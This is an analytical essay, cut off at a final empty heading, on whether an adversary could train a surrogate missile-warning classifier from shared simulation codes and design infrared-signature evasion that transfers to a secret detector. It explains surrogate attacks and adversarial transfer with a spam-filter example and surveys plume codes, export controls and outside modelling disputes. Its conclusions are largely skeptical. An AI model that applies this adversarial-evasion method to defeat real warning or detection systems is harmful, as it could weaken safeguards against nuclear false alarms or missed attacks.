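# Surrogate missile-warning detectors built from shared simulation codes, and whether evasion designed on them would transfer

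## What is a surrogate detector, and why does simulation make one thinkable?

A surrogate detector is a machine-learning model that an adversary trains to behave like a detector it cannot obtain. The technique comes from adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can make learned models fail. To fool a model she cannot obtain, a researcher builds a stand-in, finds an input that the stand-in misclassifies, and tries the same input on the original.

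In missile warning, a state keeps secret the software that classifies its sensor data as attack or no attack. An adversary using this approach would build its own version from simulated missile data, look for a missile appearance that this version misses, and count on the secret original to miss it too. How plausible this is depends first on how warning works and on where a learned detector would get its training examples.

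### How attack warning works

A ballistic missile is easiest to detect while its engines burn, because the hot exhaust, or plume, gives off intense infrared radiation that satellites can pick up from very high orbits. An object's signature is what a sensor records of it. For an infrared satellite, the signature is mainly the plume's brightness and how it changes, and for a radar it is the echo.

The American missile-warning system is the best documented. The Mitchell Institute (2022), an air-power think tank, explains in *Orbital Vigilance* that the Defense Support Program's satellites used a telescope to focus infrared radiation onto an array of up to 6,000 detector cells, processed candidate sources on board and sent the results to ground stations. In mid-2022 the successor program, the Space Based Infrared System, had five satellites in geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite circles at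 the pace of the Earth's rotation, and sensors aboard two satellites in elongated orbits. One of its sensors scans large areas continuously, and another, more sensitive, can dwell on a region of interest. The Space Force moved the last two Defense Support Program satellites to a graveyard orbit in September 2026, more than fifty years after the first launch, as Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*.

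Once the engines stop, the plume is gone and operators rely mainly on radar. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, examines an instruction that US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, issued in 2011 and released in redacted form in 2018. Newer rules may have replaced it, though Hayes thinks the basic design still holds. The command names missile-warning radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England, and it divides warning into three tasks. Detection means distinguishing a launch from noise such as aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means determining whether the launch threatens US interests, based on features such as location and direction. Notification means passing the result to command centers.

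Each task involves a trade-off between performance and false reports. Operators can shift the balance, but the command concedes that they can never eliminate false reports. Against short-range missiles in a regional war, commanders want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones. Warning of a strategic attack has to be unambiguous, so the command looks for "dual phenomenology", meaning evidence from sensors that rely on different physics. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command, then validates and assesses the event and warns both governments.

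Human judgment has mattered in missile warning. In September 1983, the Soviet warning system Oko mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile engines. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, rejected the alarm because he reasoned that nobody starts a war with only five missiles, as Tamburrini (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*.

An adversary that fooled a classifier working on satellite data would suppress or delay only the first report of a launch. Radar operators would still have their own tracks, and officers would still weigh whatever reports arrived.

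### Why a learned detector would need simulated signatures

A learned classifier takes its decision rule from labeled examples, while an older program follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. For missile warning, it would need many examples of launches and many of other infrared sources. Half a century of satellite operation has supplied plenty of examples of other sources. Albon notes that Defense Support Program sensors detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions. The same satellites also detected missiles that Iraq fired in 1991, and states regularly test missiles and launch space rockets.

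No recording exists of a nuclear missile attack. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, treats this lack of data as a weakness of any AI system meant for nuclear use. Crises and wars are rare and seldom resemble one another, so most available data reflect peacetime competition. In the study's example, developers train a missile-guidance system on the enemy's peacetime defenses and a forecast of its wartime ones. If the enemy does something else, the system may not recognize the difference or adapt. Tamburrini writes that scarce data on nuclear launches could also reduce the accuracy of a launch-detection classifier, and that synthetic data are one conceivable remedy.

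Synthetic data of this sort would come from simulation codes, programs that compute a signature from physics and from a description of the missile, its path and the sensor's viewpoint. Recorded launches can do much to teach a model to recognize a single plume, but simulation is close to the only source of data on a large salvo that the defender has never observed in flight. The claim that a detector's training data would be largely simulated is therefore an inference from the scarcity of recorded data. Neither McDonnell and colleagues nor Tamburrini documents the training set of any operational system.

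An adversary cannot get the defender's satellite recordings, which are secret. But the physics of hot gas and infrared radiation is in textbooks, and some of the software that applies it circulates outside governments. If the defender used computed signatures to fill gaps in its recordings, an adversary could compute signatures of much the same kind.

The adversary knows its own missile exactly, while the defender has to estimate it from intelligence. This advantage is less useful than it seems, because a surrogate has to reproduce the defender's detector, including its mistakes, and some of those mistakes would come from wrong estimates of the missile. An adversary that simulates its missile perfectly may therefore build a detector that is more accurate than the defender's but a less faithful copy of it.

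### What is public about machine learning in missile warning

The most direct public claim comes from SciTec, the contractor that developed new software for processing data from warning satellites. The Space Force accepted the software, part of a ground system called FORGE, for operations on September 23, 2025. SciTec (2025) announced that it had delivered "AI/ML throughout the stack" and that the system could now detect "more and stealthier threats sooner". The company did not specify which steps use learned models, but they could include cleaning up images, sorting tracks and deciding whether a launch has taken place.

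Space Systems Command, which bought the software, announced its delivery and described improved sensor processing and faster threat detection. Space Operations Command, which uses the software, described accuracy, speed and closer automation with the sensors in its own announcement of the delivery. Neither mentioned artificial intelligence. This is weak evidence either way, because a press office may omit a detail that is sensitive or that it finds unimportant, and a contractor has reasons to advertise AI.

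Statements from 2026 are broader. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, told its annual symposium that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems as it modernized the nuclear arsenal and its command network (Salem, *STRATCOM: modernization effort ‘once-in-every-other-generation’*). In September the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, asked companies for software to fuse radar, satellite, video and intelligence data on space and missile threats. The office wants alerts with confidence scores within five seconds of the data's arrival, for analysts or automated workflows, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The request concerns missile defense in general and describes a tool the Pentagon hopes to buy.

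The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended in 2021 that AI assist with early warning, launch detection and combining data from several sensors, while people kept the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI center, had said in 2019 that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause. McDonnell and colleagues cite his remark as typical of the department's caution.

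Less is public about other countries. McDonnell and colleagues report that the Russian military is developing AI for early warning and that authoritative Chinese sources contain very little about AI in China's own nuclear operations.

It is therefore not publicly known whether any operational missile-warning detector uses a learned model. If one does, the kind of model, its training data and the weight operators give its output are secret. Everything that follows about surrogates applies only if the warning chain includes a learned component whose work people or other sensors do not fully duplicate.

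### The terms, with a spam filter as the example

Suppose a mail company runs a secret spam filter, and a spammer wants to get past it. She collects spam and ordinary messages from public archives and trains her own filter, called a surrogate. Because she built the surrogate, she can mount a white-box attack on it, which is an attack with full knowledge of the model. She sees which words raise or lower the score and edits her message until it passes the surrogate. The edited message is an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it.

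She then sends the message to the company's customers. If the secret filter also lets it through, the adversarial example has transferred. Her attack on the secret filter was query-free, because she never saw that filter respond to anything beforehand.

A real spammer would have little reason to accept that restriction, because she could open a free account with the company, send herself test messages and see which ones land in the junk folder. A state can test-fire a missile in view of another country's warning satellites, but that country does not report how its classifier labelled the plume.

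Adversarial examples are a well-established weakness of neural networks. Tamburrini lists image classifiers that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles after small, calculated changes to the input. In another case, researchers used a cheap projector to alter the light falling on a stop sign, and a classifier labeled it a speed limit sign. He concludes that nobody can rule out errors of this kind in early-warning AI. This leaves open whether an adversary could deliberately cause such errors without seeing any of the system's outputs.

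### Two kinds of hiding

The spam filter also shows that a message can get through for two different reasons. In this example, every filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and flags any message that scores 3 or more. The spammer's message contains two sales words. In the public mail she collected, ordinary correspondents sign off with "regards" and spammers do not, so her surrogate has learned to treat that word as a sign that a message is legitimate. One version of the secret filter is trained on similar mail, and another on mail in which spammers also sign off with "regards".

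| Change to the message | Her surrogate (sales word +2.5, "regards" −2.5) | Secret filter, similar mail (+2, −3) | Secret filter, different mail (+2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, flagged | 4, flagged | 4, flagged |
| Add "regards" | 2.5, passes | 1, passes | 4, flagged |
| Delete one sales word | 2.5, passes | 2, passes | 2, passes |

Deleting a sales word works on all three filters because it removes evidence that any spam filter would use, but the spammer loses part of her sales pitch. Adding "regards" leaves the pitch intact, but it works only if the secret filter has learned the same quirk.

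Lowering a missile's signature, so that sensors have less to record, is the counterpart of deleting a sales word. It requires no knowledge of the defender's software, and it works as well against a hand-written rule or a human analyst as against a neural network. Its limits are physical. Hypersonic glide vehicles, which separate from a booster rocket and then maneuver through the upper atmosphere, are much dimmer in the infrared after the booster burns out and can fly below the horizon of ground radars, but their launch still produces a large plume. Masao Dahlgren, a missile-defense specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that a weapon may evade one part of the electromagnetic spectrum but that evading several is harder, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Hypersonic Missiles’ Greatest Strength Also Makes Them Vulnerable*.

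Adding "regards" corresponds to a change that leaves the missile about as bright as before but exploits a quirk in what the classifier has learned. The adversary has to know about the quirk or have a surrogate that shares it. A second sensor with different physics may not share it, and retraining may remove it. SciTec promised four more major deliveries within two years of its 2025 announcement, with continuous improvements in between, so a quirk in that kind of software might not last long.

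Only this second kind of hiding needs a surrogate, so evidence that a dim or low-flying missile is hard to detect is not evidence that surrogate-based evasion works. A single altered signature could in principle combine both kinds of hiding.

### Five conditions for success

For evasion by way of a surrogate to succeed against a real warning system, five things have to be true.

1. The adversary can obtain simulation codes close enough to those behind the defender's training data.
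2. A surrogate that it trains on those simulations comes close to the defender's detector in its decisions, and above all in its errors.
3. Adversarial examples that the adversary makes on the surrogate transfer to the defender's detector.
4. A real missile in flight can produce the altered signature, which begins as a set of numbers in a computer.
5. The adversary can know enough about all this to rely on it. The other four could hold without its ever finding out, and a government that is deciding whether to launch would need some assurance beforehand.

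An adversary needs all five conditions to hold. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about one in three. At 50 percent each, it would be about 3 percent. These percentages are invented to show how a chain of fairly likely steps can quickly become unlikely. The conditions are also linked, because shared codes should make a close surrogate easier to build, and a close surrogate should make transfer more likely. An adversary that found the defender's actual codes would therefore have reason to raise its estimates for the next two conditions.

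## Which simulation codes and physics do attacker and defender share?

For evasion to transfer, the attacker first needs simulation codes close to those behind the defender's training data. It can get them for most of the physics, because companies sell software that computes fluid flow, heat radiation and the absorption of light by air. A few government codes are unavailable to it. The larger obstacle is that the training set also contains recordings, estimates and choices that do not come from any code.

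### From a missile to a training example

An infrared signature takes five steps to compute, and each step works on the result of the one before.

The first shared element is the exhaust flow. A program computes the temperature, pressure and chemical make-up of the gas throughout the plume from the propellant, the nozzle and the missile's speed and altitude. In *Simulation of missile signatures*, a US patent on equipment for testing missile-warning systems, Gaska, Dobrinsky and colleagues (2020) describe why this is difficult. A plume is uneven and often contains shock waves, and leftover fuel burns as it mixes with the surrounding air. Solid-fuel motors also eject particles, which the program has to track along with the gas.

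The second step is to calculate the plume's radiance, which is how much infrared light it gives off in each direction. Each gas emits and absorbs at its own wavelengths. The program adds up this emission and absorption along many lines through the plume and accounts for the light that particles scatter.

The program then sends this light through the atmosphere, which absorbs some of it and adds a faint glow. Next it places the missile in a background scene with land, sea, cloud and reflected sunlight. Finally, it converts the arriving light into the numbers a particular sensor would report, including the sensor's blur and noise. An engineer can build a training set by repeating these steps for many missiles, flight paths, seasons and viewing angles, and labeling each result correctly.

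Simulating radar takes a different chain of four steps. The engineer first describes the missile's shape and surface materials. A scattering code then computes how strongly the missile reflects radio waves back to the radar from each angle, a quantity called the radar cross section. A motion model moves the missile along its path, so the echo strengthens and weakens as the missile turns. Finally, a receiver model adds noise and applies the radar's processing.

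*Transformer Models for Efficient EO/IR Signature Generation* (Highsmith and O’Farrill, 2024), a conference paper from the US defense contractor MTSI, describes a script that converts a radar code's shape files into infrared models with identical geometry. A defender that wants evidence from both radar and infrared sensors could therefore simulate the same missile for both.

### Who can use which code

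| Step | Well-known codes | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared: exhaust flow | Ansys Fluent, OpenFOAM | Fluent is commercial, OpenFOAM is open source |
| Infrared: emitted radiance | MuSES, Optical Signatures Code | MuSES is commercial, the Optical Signatures Code is a US government tool |
| Infrared: atmosphere | MODTRAN | Commercial, under license |
| Infrared: background scene | DIRSIG, MCScene | Closed source; a US university and a US company control distribution |
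| Infrared: sensor response | MuSES | Commercial |
| Radar: shape and materials | Blender | Open source |
| Radar: scattering | Ansys HFSS, XPATCH | HFSS is commercial, XPATCH is restricted to the US government and its contractors |
| Radar: motion and receiver | MATLAB | Commercial |

MODTRAN is the clearest case of a code that both attacker and defender use. According to Spectral Sciences' product page, *MODTRAN*, the company developed the code with the Air Force Research Laboratory, scientists in governments, companies and universities use it worldwide, and many operational sensor systems have it built in. A report for the Air Force Research Laboratory (2016) describes it as widely used throughout the Defense Department. In 2008 the Air Force announced that it intended to grant Spectral Sciences an exclusive license to an Air Force patent on this kind of modeling (Federal Register, *Air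 Force Department September 3, 2008*, 2008).

In *Numerical simulation of the infrared radiative signatures*, the Chinese team of Cai, Zhu and Zhang (2007) wrote their own program for the radiation from liquid-fuel and solid-fuel rocket plumes and used MODTRAN for the atmospheric step. This is direct evidence that a code standard in the US military has served plume research in another nuclear-armed state. It is not publicly known whether any missile-warning training data passed through MODTRAN. The atmospheric step also matters less as a missile climbs, because less air lies between it and the satellite.

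Attacker and defender have less in common in the codes that model the missile itself. Highsmith and O'Farrill describe the Optical Signatures Code as the standard infrared tool for threat signatures at the U.S. Missile Defense Agency and several intelligence centers. Their published comparisons from the code cover solid bodies, such as cones and a finned rocket body, but no plumes. If the defender simulated launches with government codes like this one, the attacker would have the same equations in a different program.

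Two programs that solve the same equations should give similar but not identical answers. Cai and colleagues compared some of their results with published ones and found satisfactory agreement "in most cases", though their abstract gives no figure for it. Small differences between programs would hardly matter for recognizing a launch, but they could matter much more for a surrogate, which has to share the original's errors.

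### Plume physics in the open literature

The 2007 study is one of many. In *Infrared radiation signature of exhaust plume from solid propellants*, Wang, Li and colleagues at the Beijing Institute of Technology burned three propellants with different energy content and measured the infrared spectrum of each plume. They found that the propellant's energy characteristics determine the plume's radiation. *A Study on the Influence of Flight Parameters on Two-Phase Flow* (2025), an open-access paper from a Chinese state laboratory for solid rocket propulsion, couples a model of burning gas and particles to a calculation of the radiation they emit, so it covers the first two steps of the chain.

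Such work is cited across national borders. The references in the patent by Gaska and colleagues include a 1994 Australian defense report on ultraviolet emission from rocket motors and a 2003 Dutch paper on detecting missile plumes. The US patent examiner added the paper by Cai and colleagues.

An adversary capable of building long-range missiles therefore does not depend on foreign software for plume physics. But Wang and colleagues' result also shows that the same equations give a different plume for each propellant, so the two sides' simulated launches will match only as closely as their descriptions of the missile do.

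### What export controls cover

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal agreement among states to restrict exports that help others build missiles. WorldECR's *Ringing the changes* reports that it had 35 members in 2019, and that they base the relevant parts of their national control lists on its annex. The European Union still used the annex dated 14 March 2024 (MTCR, 2024) as its reference text when it updated its own list in November 2025, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

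Item 17 of the annex, "Stealth", controls software specially designed for "reduced observables", which means making a missile harder to detect by radar, infrared, ultraviolet or sound. Notes to the item extend it to software and databases specially designed for analyzing signature reduction. The item also controls systems specially designed to measure radar cross sections. Item 16 controls software specially designed to model or simulate complete long-range rockets, including their aerodynamics and heating.

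US rules use much the same language. Entry 1D103 of the Commerce Control List, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses, applies to software specially designed for reduced observables in rockets, missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers, including software for analyzing signature reduction. The entry, reproduced in Base's *ECCN 1D103*, refers exporters to the State Department's Munitions List for similar software that counts as a defense article.

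The phrase "specially designed" narrows the controls considerably. In the MTCR's example, equipment for a missile is specially designed only if it has no other function or use. A general fluid-dynamics package or an atmospheric code has many other uses, so it would probably fall outside item 17. The annex also exempts public-domain software and technology, mass-market software and basic scientific research, so published plume studies can circulate freely.

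Export controls also apply only to transfers, so they can keep a government's own program and databases from crossing a border but can't stop another state from writing its own. The MTCR is meant to slow the spread of missiles to countries that lack them, and the adversary in this scenario already has them. Russia is a member, and China is not. The controls therefore protect the defender's particular tools and files much better than the underlying physics.

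### Synthetic infrared images as a product

Companies already sell software that simulates the whole infrared chain for training detectors. ThermoAnalytics, a US firm, makes MuSES, which computes temperatures and infrared images, and CoTherm, which automates large batches of runs. Packard (2023) writes in a company blog post, *MuSES-based Synthetic Imagery for Artificial Intelligence Applications*, that measured infrared images are scarce and collecting them takes costly field tests. Simulation software can vary the target, weather, season, time of day and viewing angle, add atmospheric effects, blur and noise, and label every image automatically.

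These are a vendor's claims about its own product. Packard also says such simulations can "closely match measured imagery", but detectors trained on simulated images often lose accuracy on measured ones, a problem engineers call the simulation-to-real gap. Packard's library covers ground vehicles, ships, aircraft and people, and the company invites inquiries only from qualified organizations.

ThermoAnalytics' *OPIR Surveillance* (2026), an announcement for a February webinar, comes closer to missile warning. OPIR, or overhead persistent infrared, is the military's name for the kind of sensing that warning satellites do. The webinar was to include a case study in which engineers trained an off-the-shelf image detector on synthetic satellite views of an adversary's ground vehicles. A warm truck is very different from a rocket plume, so the case study provides little evidence about launch detection.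 But it shows that simulated infrared images are an ordinary way to train detectors for satellite sensors, which supports the inference that a warning detector's developers would use them too.

Highsmith and O'Farrill write that their company's fast infrared solver, which can take the Missile Defense Agency's approved descriptions of enemy missiles as input, has been used to train and test "combat ID algorithms", software that identifies military objects. They do not name the algorithms or mention missile warning.

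### Neural networks in place of signature codes

Detailed signature codes are slow, and a large training set requires many runs. Highsmith and O'Farrill's main contribution is a set of neural networks that imitate such a code. They modeled three simplified satellites: a box with solar panels, a box without them and a cylinder with them. For each satellite, one network uses the satellite's path and orientation to predict the temperatures of about 5 percent of the small patches that make up its surface. A second network predicts the remaining temperatures, and conventional physics calculations then convert them all into an infrared signature.

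The networks computed temperatures 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than physics-based models, according to the paper. On 1,000 test flights, the average error in the signature stayed below 20 percent and tended to grow during a flight. The researchers then searched automatically for the flights on which the cylinder's network did worst. Errors rose for satellites in steeply inclined orbits, possibly because the training data contained few such orbits.

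Every approximation has its own errors, which matters for the shared-code claim. The contractor checked its solver against the Optical Signatures Code in well over a hundred comparisons, many of them classified, and the government had checked that code against flight and ground tests. The networks then learned from the solver. A detector trained on the networks' output would be four steps away from a measurement and could learn errors introduced at any step. Similar networks would help an adversary generate data in bulk, but the adversary's networks would make different errors from the defender's. The 2024 work concerns satellites in orbit with no engine burning, so it is uncertain how well the method would carry over to plumes.

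The same paper shows how easily a signature code can be run on guessed inputs. Its authors downloaded a model of a generic hypersonic glide vehicle from the internet, assigned it "reasonable" materials and thicknesses, and simulated its signature in less than a working day. At the time, they were building a classified model to compare with the Optical Signatures Code and with collected data. Anyone with a suitable solver can produce a plausible signature, but few people have the measurements needed to check it. Outside experts still dispute how brightly real glide vehicles glow.

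### What the adversary does not have

Six things that shape the defender's training data are secret:

- its recordings of real launches;
- its estimates of each missile's propellant, shape and materials, and the checks behind them;
- the exact response of its sensors;
- its archive of fires, sunlit clouds and other events that are not launches;
- the labels its analysts gave to those events, including the ambiguous ones;
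- the mix of cases, such as the share of simulated launches and the number of examples of each missile type.

The adversary's lack of launch recordings is a less serious gap than its lack of access to the defender's estimates of the missile. The adversary can measure its own motors on the ground, but it cannot see the errors in the defender's estimates, which its surrogate would have to copy.

An error in the assumed sensor response would distort the adversary's simulated images in a fairly regular way, and physics and published descriptions of the satellites limit how large the error can be. Outside modelers can therefore partly make up for not knowing the true response.

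The archive of non-launch events, the labels and the mix of cases probably matter most, because physics places almost no limits on them. A classifier learns a boundary between launches and other events, so the other events shape it as much as the launches do. Suppose a detector gives each event a single score, and training sets the cutoff halfway between the lowest-scoring launch and the highest-scoring harmless event. The lowest-scoring simulated launch scores 8 for both sides, but the highest harmless score is 4 in the defender's archive and 7 in the attacker's, so their cutoffs are 6 and 7.5. An altered launch that scores 7 then evades the surrogate but triggers the defender's detector, even though both sides used identical codes.

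The labels and mix of events in the training data can also move a detector's decision boundary. One team may label a space launch as a launch, while another may label it harmless. A team that fears a missed attack more than a false alarm will lower its cutoff or give launches more weight in training. US commanders make that trade-off differently for regional and strategic warning, so even one country may use more than one boundary.

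An adversary with its own warning satellites would also have a background archive. Its sensors would differ from the defender's, and its analysts would have labeled events by their own rules, so its archive would be a substitute of unknown quality for the defender's.

How much these differences matter depends on how the defender built its negative examples. Shared software would matter more if the defender also simulated its backgrounds, using scene codes that others can get. It has little reason to simulate common events such as fires and reflections, because it has half a century of satellite recordings to use instead. It might well simulate rare events, such as a large salvo seen through unusual cloud, and the two sides' data would be most alike for those.

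## How closely have outsiders modelled warning sensors from open physics?

Academics who study missile warning, somewhat like an adversary, cannot see a government's sensor data or software, so they work from published physics, general-purpose codes and official disclosures. Unlike an adversary, they publish their models and other experts criticise them, so anyone can see how large an outsider's errors are and where they come from.

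The best-known of these studies are about whether a warning system would detect a missile, and they barely cover how its software would then classify what it detected.

### The dispute over hypersonic gliders

A hypersonic glide vehicle heats up as it flies through the upper atmosphere, so it glows in the infrared even after its booster has burned out. In 2020 the Pentagon's research chief said such vehicles were at least 20 times dimmer than the targets US satellites could track, and the head of the Missile Defense Agency told senators that the US needed new satellites to see them. Tracy and Wright (2021) tested such claims in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* with a model that used only open sources.

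They modeled the HTV-2, an experimental American glider. Its shape came from a 2019 paper by Niu and colleagues in the *Chinese Journal of Aeronautics*, and its flight characteristics came from the physicist James Acton's analysis of its test flights. Equations of motion gave the glider's speed and altitude over time. To estimate the heating, Tracy and Wright treated the upper surface as a set of flat plates and applied a formula that Tauber and colleagues had published in 1987. They assumed that the surface settles at the temperature where it radiates heat as fast as the air delivers it:

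q = εσT⁴

Here q is the heat flowing into each square meter, T is the surface temperature, ε measures how well the material radiates, from 0 to 1, and σ is a physical constant. Planck's law, which gives the light a hot body emits at each wavelength, then converted the temperatures into infrared brightness as seen from above.

The last step was to compare that brightness with the satellites' sensitivity, which is secret. For the older Defense Support Program, Tracy and Wright used an estimate that Richard Garwin and Theodore Postol had based on the satellites' detection of Iraqi missiles in 1991. For the Space Based Infrared System, they used a hypothetical sensor from a 2004 American Physical Society study, based on commercially available technology. Tracy and Wright concluded that the older satellites would see the glider for most of its glide and the newer ones for nearly all of it.

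Candler and Leyva (2022), in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*, recalculated the infrared glow of the same vehicle. Their program divides the air around the glider into 15.4 million cells and solves the equations for gas flow and the chemistry of very hot air in each. Their estimates were 9 to 17 times lower than Tracy and Wright's. The table compares the two sets of estimates at one flight speed, with Tracy and Wright's set to 100 in each infrared band.

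| Estimate | Older satellites' band | Newer satellites' band |
|---|---|---|
| Flat plates and heating formula | 100, visible | 100, visible |
| Fluid dynamics, same altitude | 11, not visible | 8, visible |
| Fluid dynamics, recalculated altitude | 7, not visible | 6, visible |

### Where the difference came from

One cause was the glider's angle to the oncoming air. Candler and Leyva inferred an angle of 5.5 degrees from the published temperatures. At that angle, their program gave the glider a lift-to-drag ratio of 0.40, compared with the 2.6 that Tracy and Wright had assumed, and the glider could not have held level flight.

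But Tracy and Wright (2023), in a reply also titled *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*, say that their calculation corresponded to an angle of zero. Even with the equations and results, one team recovered a different input from the one the other team says it used, and the exchange does not explain the mismatch.

The heating formula was another cause. It rests on two Space Shuttle cases at less than half the glider's speed, and Candler and Leyva found that it greatly overstated the surface temperature under the glider's conditions. Researchers had previously compared their own program with Shuttle flight data, and it came within 100 kelvin of the measured temperature at almost all of 16 sensors.

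The two teams also disagreed about the ballistic coefficient, a measure of how little the air slows a vehicle. Tracy and Wright used 13,000 kilograms per square meter, and Candler and Leyva calculated 4,680. The lower value changes the glider's altitude, which accounts for the last row of the table.

Tracy and Wright had also assumed turbulent airflow over the upper surface, while Candler and Leyva expected smooth flow. In the fluid-dynamics program, this choice made almost no difference to the upper surface at the angle they considered correct.

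In their reply, Tracy and Wright called the new aerodynamic data a significant improvement on their own assumptions. They reran their model with a formula for smooth flow and compared it with the fluid-dynamics result at zero angle of attack. The two differed by less than 30 percent, whereas the original estimates had differed more than tenfold. The test was limited because the glider would not normally fly at that angle and the formula breaks down at larger ones.

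The reply also explains why Acton's ballistic coefficient was wrong. Acton had chosen his values so that a simulated flight matched the recorded one. Changing the coefficient barely alters the speed, range or flight time of the glide, because the glider moves to an altitude where it experiences about the same drag. The flight record therefore constrained the lift-to-drag ratio fairly tightly but the ballistic coefficient only loosely. Heating depends strongly on both. Replacing Acton's ballistic coefficient with the new one cut the predicted infrared emission by about half.

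Two models that fit the same flight record can give values that differ by a factor of two for a quantity nobody recorded. An adversary could therefore build a surrogate detector that matches every public fact about the defender's detector but still mispredicts that detector's unobserved decisions.

### What stayed unresolved

Tracy and Wright originally checked their results against fluid-dynamics calculations by Niu and colleagues. The estimates agreed to within about 8 percent in two infrared bands, which seemed to be good evidence for the simpler model. But for the same shape in similar conditions, Niu and colleagues calculated more than five times as much emission in the newer satellites' band as Candler and Leyva did, even though both teams used similar methods. The teams assumed different altitudes, which explains some of the gap, but Tracy and Wright doubt that it explains all of it.

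The two fluid-dynamics teams also disagree about how strongly the emission depends on the glider's angle. Nobody in the exchange cites a measurement of the HTV-2's infrared emission that could settle either point. Agreement between two outsiders' models was therefore weaker evidence than it looked, and access to a more sophisticated code did not guarantee agreement.

Both sides concluded that the Space Based Infrared System would detect the glider, but they used the same estimate of the system's sensitivity, so an error in that estimate could make both conclusions wrong. Tracy and Wright acknowledge that the system's actual limits could matter at lower speeds, but add that an attacker could not be confident of escaping detection. The disagreement about the Defense Support Program matters less now that the Space Force has retired the program's last satellites.

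The exchange concerned only the glide. Neither side disputed that the satellites would see the much brighter launch plume.

Both sides used the same heat balance and radiation law, and most of the error came from the description of the vehicle and its heating. If a defender's engineers simulated a foreign glider from incomplete intelligence, their training data could contain an error as large as Tracy and Wright's, and a faithful surrogate would have to reproduce it. Recordings of the glider in flight would let the defender correct some of the error, making what remained even harder for an outsider to guess.

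### Reconstructions of Russia's warning satellites

Russia's early-warning satellites are a different test, because outsiders tried to work out the capabilities of a real secret system. They started with the satellites' orbits, which a state cannot easily hide.

Pavel Podvig, an analyst at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, used tracking data that NASA distributed and an online bulletin board reposted to work out which of Russia's Oko early-warning satellites were still working (*The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, 1994). The satellites flew in elongated orbits that shift over time because the Earth is not a perfect sphere, so a working satellite had to correct its orbit about every 70 to 90 days. Podvig took a missed correction as a sign that a satellite had stopped working. In May 1993 he found a working satellite in each of the system's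 nine slots, along with two that had probably failed.

He also inferred from the orbits how the system worked. Each satellite watched American missile fields at a grazing angle, so that a rising missile appeared against dark space instead of sunlit clouds. He calculated that at least one satellite was always in position. Until March 1981, the areas they watched lay 30 degrees farther west, where they could see Soviet space launches but not American missile fields. He concluded that the Soviet Union was still testing the system during that period.

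He could not determine whether a newer group of geosynchronous satellites could look straight down and detect a plume against the Earth, because their positions were consistent with either answer.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, extended the method to the sensors. Russian satellites sent data to the ground about 15 times faster than American ones. Forden and his colleagues used the two data rates to estimate how much of the Earth each type of satellite could watch. The estimate depends on their assumption that the Russian satellites did no processing on board.

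They used geometry to explain the 1983 false alarm. When the alarm sounded, a straight line from the satellite through the main missile field in Montana pointed at the sun. High clouds there could have reflected concentrated sunlight into the sensor. The positions of the sun and the satellite were known, but the clouds were a guess, as the authors acknowledged. According to Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022), an investigation also blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds, though the article does not cite a published record.

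### An attempt to infer the alarm rule

Forden and colleagues came closest to modeling a warning system's decisions when they examined an alarm from January 1995. Russian radars had detected a research rocket that Norwegian and American scientists launched to study the Northern Lights, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin. Forden and colleagues compared the rocket's flight with that of an American Trident submarine missile. The two would have looked alike to a low-resolution radar in speed, altitude and the timing of discarded parts. They called it "a near certainty" that the radar computers were programmed to raise an alarm at such a pattern.

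This is a reasonable inference, but they had only one event to go on, and Russia never released the official details. Many rules would have raised an alarm for that rocket, including one that reacted to speed alone and one that required all three features. To tell these rules apart, an outsider would need to know how the computers responded to other rockets. The authors also report that the Soviet and Russian operators later changed the satellite system's hardware and software to filter out events like the one in 1983, so an outsider's model of the old rule would have become outdated.

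### What could later be checked

Anyone with tracking data can repeat Podvig's count of working satellites. The ground radars were also fairly easy to check. Forden and colleagues described gaps in Russia's radar coverage, including one that opened after a station in Latvia closed. Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, reported the location of a radar at Vorkuta in August 2016. That December it reported that three radars due to enter service the next year would leave no gaps, which implies that some gaps remained until then.

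The sensors have been much harder to check than the orbits, which are public. Podvig and Postol, who wrote the 2000 article with a third author, have both studied the orbits for decades, but in 2022 they disagreed about Tundra, a newer generation of satellites that Russia first launched in 2015. Podvig told Washington Monthly that the satellites "appear" able to look down at the Earth, but he offered no hard evidence. Postol inferred from their number and spacing that they still rely on a grazing view. In 2000, he and his co-authors had considered similar evidence, the positions reserved for Russia's geosynchronous satellites, and judged that it probably did not mean Russia lacked the technology to look down.

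They also left open what operators would do with a warning. Forden and colleagues wrote that the danger of accidental nuclear war might be greater than ever, because so much of the Russian system had failed. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, agreed that the decline was serious but thought it very unlikely to raise the risk of error. He argued that the Soviet Union had never had complete coverage and had given warning a limited role in its nuclear operations. The two assessments drew on much the same facts about satellites and radars and differed mainly about command procedures, which nobody can infer from satellite orbits.

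### Ufimtsev and the F-117

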